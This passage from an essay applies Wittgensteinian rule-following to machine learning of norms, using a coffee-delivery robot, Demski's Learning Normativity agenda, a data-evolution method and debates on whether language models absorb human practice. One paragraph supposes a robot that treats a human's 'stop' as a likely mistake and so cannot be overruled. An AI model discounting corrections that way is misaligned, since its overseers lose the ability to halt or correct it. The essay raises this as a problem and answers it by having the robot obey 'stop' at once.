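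Their positive proposals include explicit moral reasoning and teaching values by showing rather than telling, so that the machine develops a virtuous character. Showing may well convey more than a list of prohibitions, but a set of demonstrations is finite, so it has the same problem as the three example traces.

Another Wittgensteinian proposal is that a machine should learn from many people in many settings, and associate each judgement with the background of the person who made it. On this view, people would continue rules differently without shared training, social life and culture. The trainers would say whether a result was satisfactory but not why, because explanations are open to interpretation.

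This would help if the night staff and the day staff want different things from the robot. A learner that pooled their verdicts would find contradictions, while one that recorded who gave each verdict could learn two rules. But refusing to explain is a serious drawback, because a bare verdict excludes far fewer rival rules than a sentence of explanation does. The proposal is also untested, and its supporters accept that it doesn't settle what to do in unforeseen situations.

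### Feedback that may itself be wrong

If neither examples nor rules settle every case, someone has to be able to correct the robot when a new case turns out badly, but people's corrections are sometimes wrong. Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) proposed a research agenda for machines that learn correct behaviour without a perfect source of information about it. People's behaviour reveals a lot about their norms, but it includes their mistakes. Their approval is informative but not definitive, and the rules they state hold only in typical cases. Demski's main example is a child learning a language, who hears plenty of errors and still learns to tell them from correct usage.

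If the person in charge marked *o c* right by mistake, Gold's learner would permanently eliminate the intended rule, "coffee, then office". A learner that assumes one verdict in twenty is a mistake would do better. Suppose it first considered the intended rule and "coffee and office in either order" equally likely. The mistaken verdict would make the either-order rule 19 times as likely as the intended one. One later verdict of "wrong" on the same trace would make the two rules equally likely again, and a second would make the intended rule 19 times as likely as the other.

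The figure of one in twenty is an assumption, and Demski also wants the learner to be able to revise it, for instance if it finds that the slips all happen on Friday afternoons. The way it makes such revisions should be open to feedback too, and so on at each higher level. Jérémy, who reviewed the post in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, describes this as a hierarchy that Demski hopes to collapse into a single learner.

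Demski also asks for feedback on both a system's results and how it reaches them. This would help in the corridor, where we cannot tell from verdicts on deliveries whether the robot is fetching coffee or just heading for the office. Someone who could inspect the robot's rule could object to it before anyone opens a door.

Jérémy finds the class of problems worthwhile but sees several weaknesses. Language is an awkward model of correctness because it has no single correct usage; journalism and fiction, for example, have conflicting norms. The post does not define "feedback" or "process". Its ways of stopping the regress are unsatisfying because learning what people really mean by their feedback restates the problem, and a learner that judges itself will depend heavily on where it started. Demski's attempt at a formal model does not meet all the agenda's requirements. The reviewers add that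 the post does not argue that these requirements are critical for safety, though they note that Demski made that case later. Demski's series *Pointing at Normativity* collects this post and its successors.

This agenda is also in tension with the need for correction, because a robot that may treat any verdict as a slip may treat "stop, that's wrong" as one. The person could then influence the robot but not overrule it. A simple way to ease the tension is to treat a correction as both an instruction and evidence. The robot obeys "stop" at once, however likely it thinks it is that she is mistaken, and uses its model of her reliability to decide how strongly to weigh the correction as evidence about her rule. She may then halt a correct delivery and waste a cup of coffee, but the robot can't reason its way out of obeying her.

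### A series continued without a teacher

Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, use the same philosophy for a different purpose, generating the next dataset in a series. In their opening example, the numbers 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16 if each term doubles, 10 if the steps alternate between adding 2 and adding 4, or 7,004 if the terms follow a certain cubic formula.

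Their method summarises each past dataset by statistics such as its size, the distances between its points and how strongly they cluster. It extrapolates the trend in these statistics and also averages them, which is meant to capture Wittgenstein's idea that members of a family resemble one another without any one feature common to all. It then mixes rows from the old datasets and picks the mixture that best matches both the extrapolated and the averaged statistics. In one test, the past datasets were 600 images of the digits 0 and 1, then 600 of 4 and 9, then 900 of 6, 7 and 8. The method produced 1,350 images, containing six different digits when it had the labels and five when it did not.

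Ghojogh and Ghojogh call 1,350 reasonable because the sizes were rising, but a series that uses each size twice would continue with 900. The method cannot decide between these, because it receives only past datasets and their labels, and nobody corrects it. Yet by their own account of Wittgenstein, practice and correction make a continuation right. The choice of statistics plays the same role as the alphabet does for automata, so the method extrapolates smoothly in one vocabulary. It may still be useful for making plausible data, but it does not show how to continue a rule that someone intends. Given the logs of a hundred deliveries, such a method would produce a plausible next log without settling whether that delivery would be what the person wanted.

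### Is human practice already in the data?

Many engineers would say that this worry is out of date. A language model has been trained on a great many examples of people asking for coffee, bringing it and complaining about it, so it does not take "coffee" to mean "coffee until the hundredth delivery, and something else afterwards". If Kripke's sceptical solution is right that agreement within a community sustains talk of meaning, then a system trained on the community's words has absorbed that agreement, and quus-like readings are no more of a danger in a robot than in a new colleague.

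This objection seems right for most cases. Nobody building a delivery robot on top of a language model needs to spend money ruling out grue, and the results in *L\*LM* suggest that the model's grasp of a description helps. The objection is weaker for rare cases, because a record of agreement consists mostly of common ones. Suppose two customs give the same answer in all but one delivery in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 deliveries has about a 90 per cent chance of missing every case where they differ, but a robot that makes fifty deliveries a day will meet such a case about once every 200 days. A much larger record would include some of these cases, though it might also show that people disagree about them.

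The record also goes out of date. If an office decides that deliveries must no longer interrupt meetings, last year's logs will not reflect the change. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes the work of Gillian Hadfield, who studies how groups classify behaviour as acceptable or not and finds that norms come out of continuing interaction within groups. The article contrasts this with the usual approach of embedding values in a machine as if they were fixed.

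Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, gives a more radical reply. Fenoglio accepts that language models reproduce the regularities of human practice, but argues that only people enforce its standards and answer for the consequences. On this view, a more capable model would not change this, because taking part in a practice means being open to challenge and sanction, and no test of behaviour can establish that. Fenoglio concludes that alignment is a matter of designing constraints within human institutions.

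That argument is more useful for deciding who is responsible than for predicting what the robot will do. If no behaviour could count as evidence that a machine has joined the practice, then an engineer can't use the thesis to predict whether this machine will handle a cold cup sensibly, and a robot could follow the office's customs perfectly without any standing in it. The argument does explain why the robot shouldn't have the last word just because it predicts well. When it meets a case that the office has never discussed, there may be no answer for it to predict until the people there decide on one.
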